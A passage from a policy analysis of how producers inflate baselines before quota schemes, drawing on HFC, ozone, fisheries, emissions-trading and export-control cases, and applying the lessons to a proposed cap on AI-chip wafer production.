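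Researchers and journalists write about quota schemes in which they suspect gaming, so these cases are not a fair sample. The table is better evidence of how producers inflate a baseline than of how often they do.

### Years that have already ended

A retrospective baseline works because producers can't raise their output in a year that is already over. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on 16 September 1987. It set each industrialised country's limits as percentages of that country's 1986 production and consumption of ozone-destroying gases. A country that had inflated its 1986 figures would therefore have raised the total allowed under the treaty as well as its own share.

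Negotiators agreed on the baseline year more easily than on the cuts. The UN Environment Programme's record of a negotiating session before the signing includes a proposal to freeze production and use at 1986 levels in 1990, then cut production by 20 percent every two years until it reached zero in 2000. The signed treaty kept 1986 as the baseline but required only a freeze, a 20 percent cut in consumption by mid-1994 and another 30 percent by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

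The United States later used past years for its HFC baseline. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, bases the national limit on average production and consumption in 2011–2013, plus a small addition for older gases. The limit falls in steps from 90 percent of that baseline to 15 percent by 2036. The American rules use different years for company quotas, whereas China, where HFC makers had raced to raise output, used 2020–2022 for both its national baseline and its company quotas.

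Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decide how to divide allowances among companies. The agency averages each company's three highest years from 2011 to 2019, divides that average by the sum of all companies' averages, and multiplies the resulting fraction by the allowances available. Under this formula, a company with an inflated record could take allowances from its rivals but could not raise the national limit.

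When the EPA wrote its rule for 2024–2028, several importers asked it to count 2020 and 2021 too. EPA (2023) refused, largely because imports in 2021 had risen to about 215 percent of the 2020 level. The next largest rise since 2011 had been to 167 percent of the previous year's level. Five companies accounted for about 97 percent of the net increase in 2021, and some importers had little or no earlier history in the business. The agency concluded that companies had stockpiled gas before the limits began, and that some were probably "gambling" on an allocation based on company records.

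The import figures are consistent with either of those motives. Importers would need allowances from 2022, and HFCs do not spoil, so a company could sensibly have stockpiled them in 2021 even if it expected those imports not to count toward its baseline. A retrospective baseline prevents companies from gaining a larger quota this way, but they can still profit from buying or making goods before a limit makes them scarce.

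IGas, an importer that supplies refrigerant for existing equipment, sued over the exclusion of 2020. A federal appeals court ruled against it in August 2025 in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Pan, 2025). The court accepted two of the agency's reasons: the pandemic had made 2020 unrepresentative, and new reference years would disrupt the market. Those reasons were enough to decide the case, so the court did not rule on stockpiling. Regulators who exclude a year because of gaming therefore get more support from the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Alaskan halibut, which accepted that reason directly. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined another refrigerant company's request to review the IGas decision, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*.

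Baselines drawn from past years become outdated as industries change. The importers told the EPA that its formula reflected a market that no longer existed. In Europe, *Free allocation in the 3rd EU ETS period* (2016) found that allowances based on activity before the recession were likely to leave manufacturers with a surplus. OPEC+'s October 2018 baselines also gave some members quotas they could not fill.

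Basing quotas on a single past year also puts producers who had bad luck that year at a lasting disadvantage. SPRFMO recorded that Chile warned the other jack mackerel countries in 2010 that events beyond its control had disrupted its fleet, and that its fishing that year might not be normal. The organisation later used 2010 catches to divide the fishery.

### A cutoff when talks open

Governments that have not yet chosen a formula can announce, on the day talks open, that nothing produced from then on will count toward quotas. Producers then know that raising output will earn them no quota, even though they don't know how governments will divide the quotas. In the most encouraging example, Alaska's halibut fishery, fishing after 1990 earned no quota, and the number of operations fell over the next four years.

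However, a cutoff at the opening of formal talks may be too late. Members of Congress first introduced the American HFC bill in 2018. The House held a hearing in January 2020, senators gathered information from March, and a compromise followed in September, three months before the Act passed. A cutoff on the day of passage would have given companies most of a year to react. The EPA's reference period ended in December 2019, just before the hearing, but the agency chose it only in 2021. An importer deciding in 2020 how much to buy could not have counted on that year being excluded.

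A government can avoid this by announcing a cutoff date that has already passed, as the North Pacific fisheries council did for sablefish in 1985. But it is hard to persuade producers that the date will hold, and that council later ignored its own. A cutoff also becomes harder to defend the longer the talks last, because it excludes more people with a genuine business.

### Averages and best years

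Averaging makes inflation more expensive but not impossible. Suppose four producers each make 100 units a year, and governments will divide a fixed cap between them. One producer doubles its output in the fifth and final year. The table compares four rules in this case, in one where the producer doubles its output for two years, and in one where a newcomer grows honestly from 40 units to 60, 80, 100 and 120.

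| Rule | Baseline after a one-year surge | Share of the cap (25% before) | Baseline after a two-year surge | Newcomer's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final year only | 200 | 40% | 200 | 120 |
| Average of the last three years | 133 | 31% | 167 | 100 |
| Best three of five years | 133 | 31% | 167 | 100 |
| Output two years before the final year | 100 | 25% | 100 | 80 |

Under the final-year rule, one extra unit of output adds one unit to the baseline. With a three-year average, the producer must make three extra units for the same gain. In the earlier example of four equal producers, an extra unit of baseline was worth 1.5 and cost 1, so everyone inflated. A three-year average would have raised the cost to 3 and stopped them. But China's refrigerant makers also faced a three-year average, and the quota was valuable enough that inflating still made sense at triple the cost.

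Longer averages dilute a surge further. Regulators based most of the surf clam quota on average catches over 19 years, so a boat with an otherwise steady catch would have raised its average by only about 5 percent if it had doubled its catch in one year. But the talks lasted several years, and owners could fish harder in each year.

The three-year average and the best-three rule give the same results in the table because the producer's earlier output was steady. If a fire instead halves output in the fourth year and the producer then returns to 100, its three-year average is 83, while its best three years still average 100. Protecting producers from such accidents is the main argument for letting them choose their best years.

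Counting only the best three of five years also lets producers raise their baselines by shifting output between years. A producer that usually makes 100 units a year, and whose goods keep well, could make 150 in each of three years and 25 in each of the other two. Its total would be the usual 500, so a baseline averaging all five years would stay at 100, but one averaging the best three would be 150.

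Some European governments removed much of the protection that averaging offers. Buchner and colleagues describe how, in Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic, a plant could in some cases replace its average with more recent emissions if these were higher. For plants with this option, one high year counts in full.

American importers argued that averaging would also correct for stockpiling in 2020 and 2021, but the EPA disagreed. If both years had been among a company's best three, they would have made up two thirds of its baseline. Newcomers would have gained even more, because a company with fewer than three years of data gets the average of the years it has. A company that first imported in 2021 would have received full credit for that year's stockpiling.

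Best-year rules also inflate the total, because companies have their best years at different times and their baselines add up to more than the industry made in any one year. The EPA keeps this from raising the limit by scaling its allowances to a fixed total. In 2023 most companies received 32 percent less than the average of their best three years, partly because of this scaling and partly because the limit itself was below the national baseline. The jack mackerel countries let each participant keep its best year's tonnage without scaling. The ceilings they agreed in 2009 added up to about 40 percent more than the 2007 fleet's tonnage, or 60 percent more once Russia and Peru had reported higher tonnage.

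### A ten-year lag

Governments may not want to freeze shares permanently. The American sulphur dioxide programme based power plants' allowances on the fuel they had burned in 1985–1987, and was due to keep doing so for decades. In *The Ten-Year Rule*, Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues (2005) looked for a way to update baselines in the European carbon market without giving plants much reason to inflate them.

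One proposal is to base each year's allowances on activity about ten years earlier. If the first baseline were the average for 2000–2002, plants would keep it through 2011. The baseline would then move forward one year at a time, so allowances for 2012 would depend on 2001–2003 and those for 2013 on 2002–2004. An extra tonne in 2003 would therefore earn a third of an allowance in each of 2012, 2013 and 2014, or one allowance in total after about ten years.

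An allowance worth P that arrives n years from now is worth P/(1 + r)ⁿ today, where r is the discount rate. At 10 percent, a ten-year delay reduces its value to 0.39P, which removes about 60 percent of the incentive. By contrast, if a permanent quota is based on a single year that producers know in advance, one extra unit of output in that year brings one unit of quota every year from then on, which is worth 10P at the same discount rate.

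The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the producer discounts the future.

| Delay | Example | Value today at 10% | Value today at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | A model rule for nitrogen oxides in the eastern United States | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 7 years | The EU's present rules, on average | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 10 years | The proposal by Åhman and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.74 |

A private company with a high cost of capital might ignore quota that is ten years away. A government, or a company that can borrow at a government's rates, would still value that quota at three quarters of what it would be worth today. Doubt about whether the scheme will last that long further reduces the incentive for both to inflate their baselines.

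The lag also gives owners little reason to keep a plant running just to protect a claim, because a plant that closes keeps receiving allowances for about ten years. But a growing producer has to wait just as long for its growth to count. Åhman and colleagues would give new plants allowances from a reserve during their first ten years, preferably based on installed capacity and a standard rate of use, because owners could game forecasts of their own output. Such a reserve would be a poor fit for a limit meant to discourage new capacity, since producers would get quota from it by building plants.

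### Audits

An audit makes false claims riskier, but it does not stop a producer from earning a larger baseline by actually expanding. China's refrigerant makers earned their quotas by producing real gas that inspectors could count, and yearly OPEC+ audits would reward members for drilling.

Records that companies filed for some other purpose are especially useful, because the companies had less reason to exaggerate. The EPA drew on a greenhouse gas reporting programme with figures going back to 2011, well before the HFC law. Most European governments had nothing comparable when they set up their carbon market.

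Even good records can leave a dispute about who should get credit for past activity. Several companies may be involved in one shipment of refrigerant, and the EPA worried that more than one would claim it. The agency decided to credit whichever company had first reported the shipment. The jack mackerel countries had no such rule when Russia and Peru both counted the same fish.

Audits take time as well as money. The EPA went through several rounds of corrections with companies, and OPEC+ postponed its new baselines after members objected to the engineers' results. Producers who benefit from the old figures have an incentive to ask for another round of review.

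### Standstills

A standstill limits expansion while talks continue, whereas a cutoff only denies quota for it. The difference matters if the eventual limit is meant to keep something scarce. American imports of HFCs more than doubled in 2021, and importers kept the gas even though the EPA gave them no quota for buying it. A standstill on imports would have prevented the stockpile.

The jack mackerel talks are the best test among these cases, and the result was mixed. The voluntary freeze held in 2008 but not in 2009, its last year. An exception also let countries with no fleet in the fishery in 2007 add ships.

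Checking was weak too. The 2009 revision asked governments to use satellite tracking and catch reports to verify that their ships had been in the area. By July 2010, Peru had reported tracking confirmation for 3 of the 13 ships it then listed, according to SPRFMO.

A standstill therefore needs a firm definition of what may not grow and some means of inspection, and it should last until the final agreement rather than expire on a set date. Producers in a growing market lose sales during the talks, and those who already have spare capacity lose less than those about to build. Countries that expect to lose from a standstill can refuse to join or demand exceptions.

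### Plants under construction

A past baseline is hard on a producer that has paid for half a factory. The Montreal negotiators met this problem with a clause in Article 2 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. An industrialised country could add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 production if the plant met several conditions:

- Builders had started work, or the country had signed a contract, before 16 September 1987, the day of the signing.
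- National legislation had provided for the plant before 1 January 1987.
- The country completed the plant by the end of 1990.
- The extra output did not raise the country's yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms a person.

The country also had to notify the treaty's secretariat by the time it added the production. The main beneficiary was the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times reported that it would be able to finish plants it was already building. The clause suited Soviet planning because the completion deadline was also the end of the five-year plan.

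The condition about legislation did most to prevent gaming. If a contract had been enough, a government could have signed one in the last weeks of the talks, but it could not add a plant to its 1986 legislation after the fact. The ceiling on consumption set a further limit, which for a country of 280 million people was about 140,000 tonnes a year, with each gas weighted by its effect on ozone. Because exports do not count as consumption, a plant that sold its output abroad could have grown without reaching that ceiling.

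The clause still loosened the treaty. A plant making 10,000 tonnes a year would have added 10,000 tonnes to a limit frozen at the 1986 level, and 5,000 tonnes once the limit had fallen to half that level. Under a fixed cap, the same plant would have taken its quota from other producers, who would then have had good reason to ask whether the building site existed.

Timing matters even more in industries where plants take years to build. Companies there usually have several projects at different stages, from a signed letter to a finished building, and a baseline rule that counts projects at the earliest stages gives them a reason to start more.

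### Auctions and equal shares

If governments auction the quota, producers gain nothing by inflating their past output, because it doesn't earn them any quota. Åhman and colleagues thought auctions were the only method that would meet all the economic objections to free allowances. The revenue goes to the public, and newcomers can bid on the same terms as everyone else.

Producers who expect free quota usually resist auctions. Buchner and colleagues found that in the EU's pilot phase only four of the 25 governments auctioned any allowances, and only Denmark auctioned the full 5 percent the rules permitted. Unusually, the Danish electricity industry favoured auctions. It believed free allocation put it at a disadvantage, because Denmark's strict national target left it with fewer allowances than its foreign competitors had.

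The auctioned share has grown since. Löfgren, Burtraw and colleagues, in *Architecture of the EU Emissions Trading System in Phase 3*, put it at about half of all allowances in the phase that began in 2013, and CONCITO's *Phasing out and better targeting of free allowances* gives about 57 percent. Free allowances seem to have won industry's consent at the start, and governments later withdrew some of them. Åhman and colleagues proposed such a transition, with ten years of free allocation followed by steadily larger auctions.

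The EPA considered auctions for HFCs but did not propose them. Most companies and associations that commented were opposed, warning of higher prices and of jobs moving abroad, and two argued that the law gave the agency no power to charge. An international cap would add the question of which government receives the money. Auctions also leave some reason to build early, since a producer with more plants can use more quota and so can afford to bid for it.

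Equal shares also don't depend on past output, but someone has to decide who gets one. Where a small catch record was enough to qualify, as in the wreckfish fishery, that record became very valuable. If the shares went to companies, a company would have a reason to split in two to get a second share.

### Objections to past dates

Companies that invested after the reference period have the clearest complaint, because they get less than rivals that have been shrinking for years, even if they invested with no thought of quotas. Regulators usually respond by setting aside part of the total for new entrants. In the pilot phase of the EU's emissions trading system, every government kept some allowances for new plants. Among the ten countries that Buchner and colleagues studied, these reserves ranged from 0.5 to 6.5 percent of the total.

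A standing reserve for new entrants gives companies a reason to enter just to get quota. The EPA limited this by letting new importers apply only once. They had to show a realistic business plan, and together they received about 2.5 percent of the 2023 consumption limit. The agency kept those importers in the scheme afterwards but set up no second reserve. Newcomers can also buy allowances from existing holders, which keeps the market open, but late entrants then pay for what their competitors got free.

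Producers who cut back early have a related grievance, because their restraint lowers their baseline. Most of the ten European governments made no allowance for early cuts. They often had no data from before the cuts, and they could not easily tell whether a plant had reduced its emissions out of foresight or because business was bad. A long baseline period with a choice of years helps somewhat. An American company that reduced its HFC output in 2017 could still use its figures from 2011 to 2013.

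Past baseline dates also create pressure for exemptions, since every producer hurt by the date will ask for one. The Montreal clause shows that negotiators can limit an exemption with conditions that nobody can meet after the fact. The jack mackerel exception, whose only condition was "voluntary restraint", shows the result of vague conditions.

Producers may also predict which past years the baseline will use, which is a harder problem. If governments habitually choose the last few years before talks, a company that expects talks can start inflating its baseline now. The EPA acknowledged in its 2021 rule that a forward-looking company might have been stockpiling in any year, and importers quoted this to argue that 2020 was no worse a baseline year than the others. The agency's evidence against 2020 was much weaker than its evidence against 2021, because imports in 2020 were about the same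 as in 2019.

Producers can't always predict which year will count, though. A company that gives a particular year a one-in-five chance of counting will value an extra unit of baseline from that year at a fifth of its full worth. In the example of four equal producers, that reduces the expected gain from 1.5 to 0.3, well below the cost of 1. To be sure of raising its baseline, the company would have to inflate its output for years. Governments can exploit this by choosing an older period than producers are likely to guess, but older data give a less accurate picture of the industry.

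None of these rules discourages inflation if producers expect governments to reopen it. The EPA's first HFC rule covered only 2022 and 2023, and the agency announced that it might change the method for 2024. One company later complained that the EPA should not penalise those who had expected it to use later reference years. The agency replied that any such expectation was speculation. It then promised to review the method before 2029, which gives companies a new reason to expect a change.

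The EPA had good reason to keep its options open, since companies enter and leave the market and some gases may run short. But it could respond to those changes without giving credit for recent output. Governments can lower the total quota, let producers trade their shares, or enlarge a reserve without changing the reference years. If they want shares to follow changes in the industry, they can set the schedule for updating the baseline at the start and use a long lag, so that producers know the baseline will change and that a surge in output today will gain them little.

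## What chipmakers could inflate, and how the industry has acted before earlier limits

Governments would have to decide what a wafer baseline counts before they could choose its reference years. What they count largely determines how fast a chipmaker could inflate the baseline. A chipmaker can raise its announced capacity in a day with a press release, but it needs years to get output from a new fab. The methods of gaming described here are inferences from how fabs work and from the earlier cases.

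| What the baseline counts | How a chipmaker could raise it | How fast | Main cost | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Start extra wafers just before the cutoff date | Weeks, if the line has room | Materials and machine time | More wafers going in than coming out |
| Wafers finished | Finish stored wafers in the reference period, or switch lines to AI chips | Months | Late deliveries, or lost phone and server orders | A dip just before the period or a drop just after it |
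| Good dies | Split a design into smaller dies, or accept more flawed ones | Months to regrade, longer to redesign | Design work | More dies without more computing power |
| Installed capacity | Add, upgrade or convert tools, or count shared tools twice | At once on paper, months to years in reality | Tools, or nothing | Output that never reaches the claimed level |
| Capacity under construction | Begin more buildings | Months | An empty building | No tools on order |
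| Announced capacity | Publish a plan | A day | Almost nothing | No site, permits or orders |

### Counting wafers and dies

An advanced wafer typically spends several months in a fab. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 AI wafers a month and each takes three months to finish. If it starts 12,000 a month in the last three months of the reference year, its starts for the year rise from 120,000 to 126,000. The extra 6,000 wafers would not be due out until the next year, and the company could scrap them before they were finished. Inspectors could prevent this by counting only wafers that the fab later finished and shipped.

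Counting finished wafers is safer, but a company can still change when it finishes them. If the same fab held back 10,000 nearly complete wafers from December until January, it would raise the new year's count from 120,000 to 130,000, or about 8 percent. Over a three-year reference period, the gain would be under 3 percent. The main downside would be a month's delay for customers who are already short of chips.

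A rise in inventory would not prove that a company was inflating its baseline. TSMC's inventory grew from 74 to 80 days in one quarter, which the company attributed to the start of two-nanometre production and strong demand for three-nanometre chips (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

A baseline that counted good dies would depend on yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, of which 42 work. If engineers split each die into two of half the size, the wafer holds 120. A random flaw now ruins only half as much silicon, so about 100 dies work. The baseline has more than doubled, while the share of silicon that works has risen only from 70 to 84 percent. Chipmakers also sell some flawed dies with the faulty parts switched off, so they could argue about which dies count as good.

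### Counting capacity

Outsiders disagree widely about how much capacity a chipmaker has. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* puts TSMC's two-nanometre capacity at the end of 2026 near 90,000 wafers a month and mentions estimates as high as 140,000. The analyst newsletter Global Semi Research (2026) treats 25,000 wafers a month as standard for one section of a TSMC fab, so the gap of 50,000 equals two sections.

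TSMC's engineers know far more than these outsiders, but even they would need a convention for measuring capacity. A chip that needs more processing steps takes more machine time, so the same tools can make fewer wafers of it. TSMC also shifts work between its seven-, five- and three-nanometre lines. Suppose a set of tools can process 20,000 wafers a month on one node or 15,000 on another. A company that listed both figures would be claiming 35,000, which it could never produce. An audit like the one OPEC+ commissioned would have to test all of a company's lines together. When a fab's tools are fully used, its output already shows roughly what it can make.

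Capacity under construction is easier to inflate because a finished building can stand for a long time without producing anything. By April 2026 TSMC had completed construction of its second fab in Arizona, but it did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. A company that wanted credit for future capacity could put up buildings and delay buying the machines. Governments could count only fabs with firm orders for machines. They could check the most important orders with ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

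Announced capacity would make a very poor baseline. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) found that one of TSMC's six planned Arizona fabs was operating, after the company had expanded its plans there several times since 2020. Fabs take years to build, so the gap is not a sign of bad faith. But chipmakers already have political reasons to announce projects. Taiwanese companies can avoid certain American tariffs only by investing set amounts in US production, so an announcement may be aimed at trade officials as much as at customers.

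### How long real expansion takes

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A company that started building when talks opened would therefore need three to five years to get the fab to full output. If the talks lasted two years and the baseline counted output, the new fab would add nothing to the company's baseline.

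TSMC already has new three-nanometre fabs under construction, and plans to begin volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona later that year and in Japan in 2028. If governments opened talks now and chose 2027 and 2028 as the reference years, some of that output would count towards TSMC's baseline, even though the company had planned it for reasons unrelated to a cap.

The supply of EUV machines limits everyone. The machines arrive more than a year after they are ordered, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 of the standard machines for 2026 and planned to add 30 percent for 2027. Morningstar expects capacity for about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 (*ASML Earnings*). But buyers have already claimed much of that. On an earnings call, ASML's chief executive said the company was taking many orders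 for 2028 and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 or even 2030.

A chipmaker that joined a capacity race today would therefore start near the back of a queue for ASML's machines. While the number of machines is fixed, each one it obtains is one its rivals cannot have, so an early order could raise its share of a future baseline and hold down theirs. ASML can speed up somewhat, and is cutting back on tests and converting research space to production to do so. But at the height of the pandemic boom, it could meet only about half of demand, according to Bits&Chips.

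Chipmakers have quicker options if they already own the buildings and tools. TSMC is converting five-nanometre tools in Tainan, Taiwan, to make three-nanometre chips, though it has not said how long each conversion takes. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. Global Semi Research estimates that TSMC's three-nanometre capacity had passed 150,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and would probably reach 180,000 to 200,000 by the end of 2026. That increase of up to a third in one year would come mostly from sections of a fab that TSMC was already filling with equipment.

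A finished accelerator also needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, whose lead times are less public. TSMC can outsource some packaging while it expands its own lines, Focus Taiwan reported. A newer method that assembles chips on large panels is still on a pilot line, and TSMC expects production in a couple of years. Memory looks harder to expand quickly. ASML reports in *Transcript video Q1 2026* (2026) that its memory customers had sold out for 2026 and expected shortages to last beyond it. Memory makers also need EUV machines, so they are waiting in the same queue as the makers of logic chips.

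These shortages would limit how much chipmakers could inflate a baseline that counted finished accelerators, but might not if it counted wafers. A chipmaker could process AI wafers, cut them into dies and store the dies until memory became available. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the number of dies with the packaging and memory bought to go with them. MIRI's draft treaty and one on the website If Anyone Builds It would both already have inspectors monitor these steps to stop chips from going missing, and the same records would help verify a baseline.

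Within a few months, a chipmaker could change which products it makes, how it labels them and when it finishes them. Within a year or so, it could upgrade tools and equip an existing building. It could not build a new fab in time to affect output in any reference period that ended within about three years.

### Deciding which wafers count

No wafer line is inherently limited to AI chips. TSMC uses its three-nanometre process for phones, cars, connected devices and AI processors. The owner can change the mix without building anything, if customers have designs ready for the process. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, rose 20 percent from the previous quarter, while its smartphone revenue fell 11 percent. Prices and the usual seasonal dip in phone sales affect these figures, so they are only a rough guide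 to how many wafers moved between uses, but they suggest that the mix can change substantially in a few months.

Relabelling, by contrast, can benefit a company twice. Suppose a fab finishes 60,000 AI wafers and 40,000 others in the reference year. If it reports 10,000 wafers of server processors as AI wafers, its baseline becomes 70,000. Once the cap begins, it goes back to calling the server processors ordinary chips, which need no quota. If the cap is meant to hold output steady and gives each producer its full baseline, the fab can make 70,000 genuine AI wafers, almost 17 percent more than before.

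A chipmaker would therefore want a broad definition of an AI wafer while governments were measuring the baseline and a narrow one afterwards. The simplest defence is to use the same definition for both periods and apply it to individual designs, so that if a server processor counted towards the baseline, every later wafer of that processor would count against the quota. The company's production records can link a wafer to a particular chip because each design needs its own set of photomasks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to expose the wafer.

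That still leaves open which designs belong on the list. Scher and colleagues would recognise AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, but packaging plants attach that memory after the wafer is finished. An inspector at the fab could check only for matrix-multiplication circuits, and many phone and laptop processors contain smaller versions of them. Inspectors would need to follow the dies to the packaging plant or examine the designs.

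Each stack of high-bandwidth memory sits on a base die, which is another borderline case. TSMC makes some of these dies on its three-nanometre process and lists them with its AI products. They are used mainly in AI accelerators but do not perform the accelerator's calculations. A company that made many base dies would want them counted in the baseline, then excluded from the cap once it had its quota. New designs would bring further disputes, for example if a company gave a new chip slightly less memory than the definition required.

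Records that predate the talks would limit how much companies could relabel. TSMC publishes its revenue by type of product every quarter, so a sudden jump in claimed AI wafers with no matching change in revenue would look suspicious. These figures couldn't settle a case, because the high-performance computing category covers more than AI. Orders and invoices held by customers such as Nvidia would be more specific.

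### Chinese buyers before the Dutch controls

The chip industry has anticipated several limits in recent years, but most were export controls on sales to China. Before these took effect, buyers rushed to stock up on goods they would soon be unable to get. Their purchases show how quickly companies respond to an expected limit, but give little evidence on whether producers would build fabs to win a quota.

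The Dutch controls on lithography machines are the best-documented case. In June 2023 the Netherlands announced that, from 1 September, ASML would need licences to export its more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. ASML's existing licences let it keep shipping to Chinese customers until the end of the year. In November, TechNode (2023) reported that China's share of ASML's sales had risen from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent (€2.44 billion) in the third.

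Shen (2023) found that China had imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines by the end of July, already more than the $2.36 billion ASML had projected for the year. In November alone it imported 16 machines worth $762.7 million, more than eleven times the value a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. Hsiao reported in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* that China's imports of all chipmaking equipment rose 46 percent in 2023, to $27.4 billion.

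Chinese companies cannot have ordered most of the machines shipped in November after the June announcement. The policy analyst Jan-Peter Kleinhans told reporters that ASML's lead time was about 18 months, so customers would have placed orders in the second or third quarter of 2022 for machines shipped at the end of 2023. According to TechNode (2023), he added that the Dutch government had approved most of November's shipments by early 2023. The buyers may still have anticipated controls, or pressed for early delivery once they knew about them.

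The same delay would make a capacity race harder to investigate. Machines that reached a fab during the reference period would reflect decisions made a year or more earlier, so inspectors would learn more from order dates than from delivery dates.

Imports did not collapse after the deadline either. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reports that China imported 32 Dutch lithography systems in January and February 2024, with imports up 256 percent from a year earlier but down 44.8 percent from the previous quarter. If the last figure compares two months with three, the monthly rate fell by only about 17 percent. Most of the equipment was for older kinds of chip, which the controls largely did not restrict, so buyers building ordinary factories would have kept importing it.

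Waiting until the last permitted month to take delivery was risky. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence to ship two machine models in 2023. A small number of Chinese customers lost machines they had expected to receive before the deadline.

### Memory and H20 chips

Chinese companies also bought ahead of American limits on high-bandwidth memory. Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more of it from Samsung since early 2024, according to Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters report from that August. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory revenue in the first half of the year (TechNode, 2024). That share alone does not show how much they stockpiled, because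 Chinese demand for AI chips was growing anyway.

The controls came in December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that suppliers needed a licence that Washington would normally refuse. The rule covered South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix as well as the American maker Micron, because the Korean companies used American equipment. Buyers who had started early in the year had most of 2024 to build up stocks.

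The next rush, for Nvidia's H20 chip, was larger. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China, and analysts estimated that it shipped about a million in 2024 for around $12 billion. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried by KrASIA.

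Several billion dollars' worth had shipped, but deliveries fell short of the million after the Trump administration required a licence for the chip in April. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion, according to GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Spent Billions on Nvidia Chips*. A supplier that prepares for a rush can lose heavily if the limit comes sooner than its customers expected.

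Fear of a ban and growing demand probably both contributed to these orders, though no one can separate their effects using these figures. Fortune (2025) reported in February that cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had set off a surge in demand, and that even small healthcare and education firms were buying servers to run them. But KrASIA's sources said that the three large companies had begun preparing for a ban in 2024, before that surge. The request for a year's supply within a few months also looks more like stockpiling than ordinary growth.

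Stockpiling of this kind could raise a chipmaker's baseline even if no chipmaker tried to game it. If governments opened talks on an AI wafer cap, cloud companies would have good reason to order chips before they became scarce. Foundries with spare capacity would fill those orders, and these real sales would raise their baselines. A foundry might also encourage some customers to order early, and an inspector would find it hard to tell those orders from the rest. Fabs that are already full could make few additional AI chips unless they dropped other products.

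### Orders for chips that nobody needs

Orders can also exaggerate demand. During a memory shortage in the late 1980s, producers worried about phantom demand, in which buyers place two or three orders for the same shipment, according to Tech Monitor. If customers need 100 wafers in total and each orders twice, the order books show 200. When supply catches up, customers cancel the duplicates, and producers have built more than customers needed.

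The account does not measure how common these orders were, but it shows why governments should be wary of using order books as evidence that a new fab is unrelated to a quota. If the baseline counted capacity under construction, duplicate orders could raise it without the chipmaker lying.

TSMC already guards against inflated forecasts by checking its customers' numbers with the cloud companies that buy from them, and ASML reports that long-term commitments from end customers support much of its demand. These safeguards would work less well if the cloud companies wanted to stock up before a cap, because they would truthfully confirm orders far above what they needed for the year.

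### The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan

Computer memory offers a closer precedent for limits on chip producers themselves. By the early 1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers. American rivals accused them of selling below cost. In September 1986, with heavy duties about to take effect, Japan agreed to prevent such sales and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in the Japanese market. Irwin (1996) recounts in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that a secret side letter mentioned a foreign share of that market slightly above 20 percent within five years.

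The agreement set minimum prices rather than export quotas. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department gave each Japanese company its own minimum based on the costs that company reported, so a company with lower costs could charge less. Companies therefore had an incentive to report low costs. Chipmakers' costs also fall as they gain experience, so higher output might eventually have given a company a lower minimum. This is an inference from the rule. In his account of the talks and their aftermath, Irwin describes no company expanding to win better terms.

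Exporters had some warning that limits might come. Early in 1986 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) offered to restrain shipments to the United States, though the American side refused. Anderson's model of export restraints would predict a rush to export before such a deal. The available figures show no rush, but they reveal little about what exporters did in 1986. They come from a case over 64-kilobit DRAM and show Japan's share of American consumption falling from 29.3 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985, before MITI's offer and while buyers were moving to newer chips.

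After the agreement, MITI limited output through informal pressure. It surveyed manufacturers and users every three months, then published forecasts of supply and demand. It expected each company to keep its production close to the forecasts. In February 1987 it urged a 10 percent cut in output. Japan later told a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade treaty of the time, that the forecasts were not binding and that it did not allocate output to individual companies, according to GATT's *Japan* (1988).

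Toshiba, however, said that its output of one-megabit memory chips was tied to MITI quotas and was 50 percent below its own plan for 1987, according to Tech Monitor. MITI denied setting limits, while Hitachi acknowledged following the ministry's guidelines. If Toshiba was right, some producers had quotas but no published formula. They might then have guessed, as OPEC's members had, that a larger baseline would bring a larger quota.

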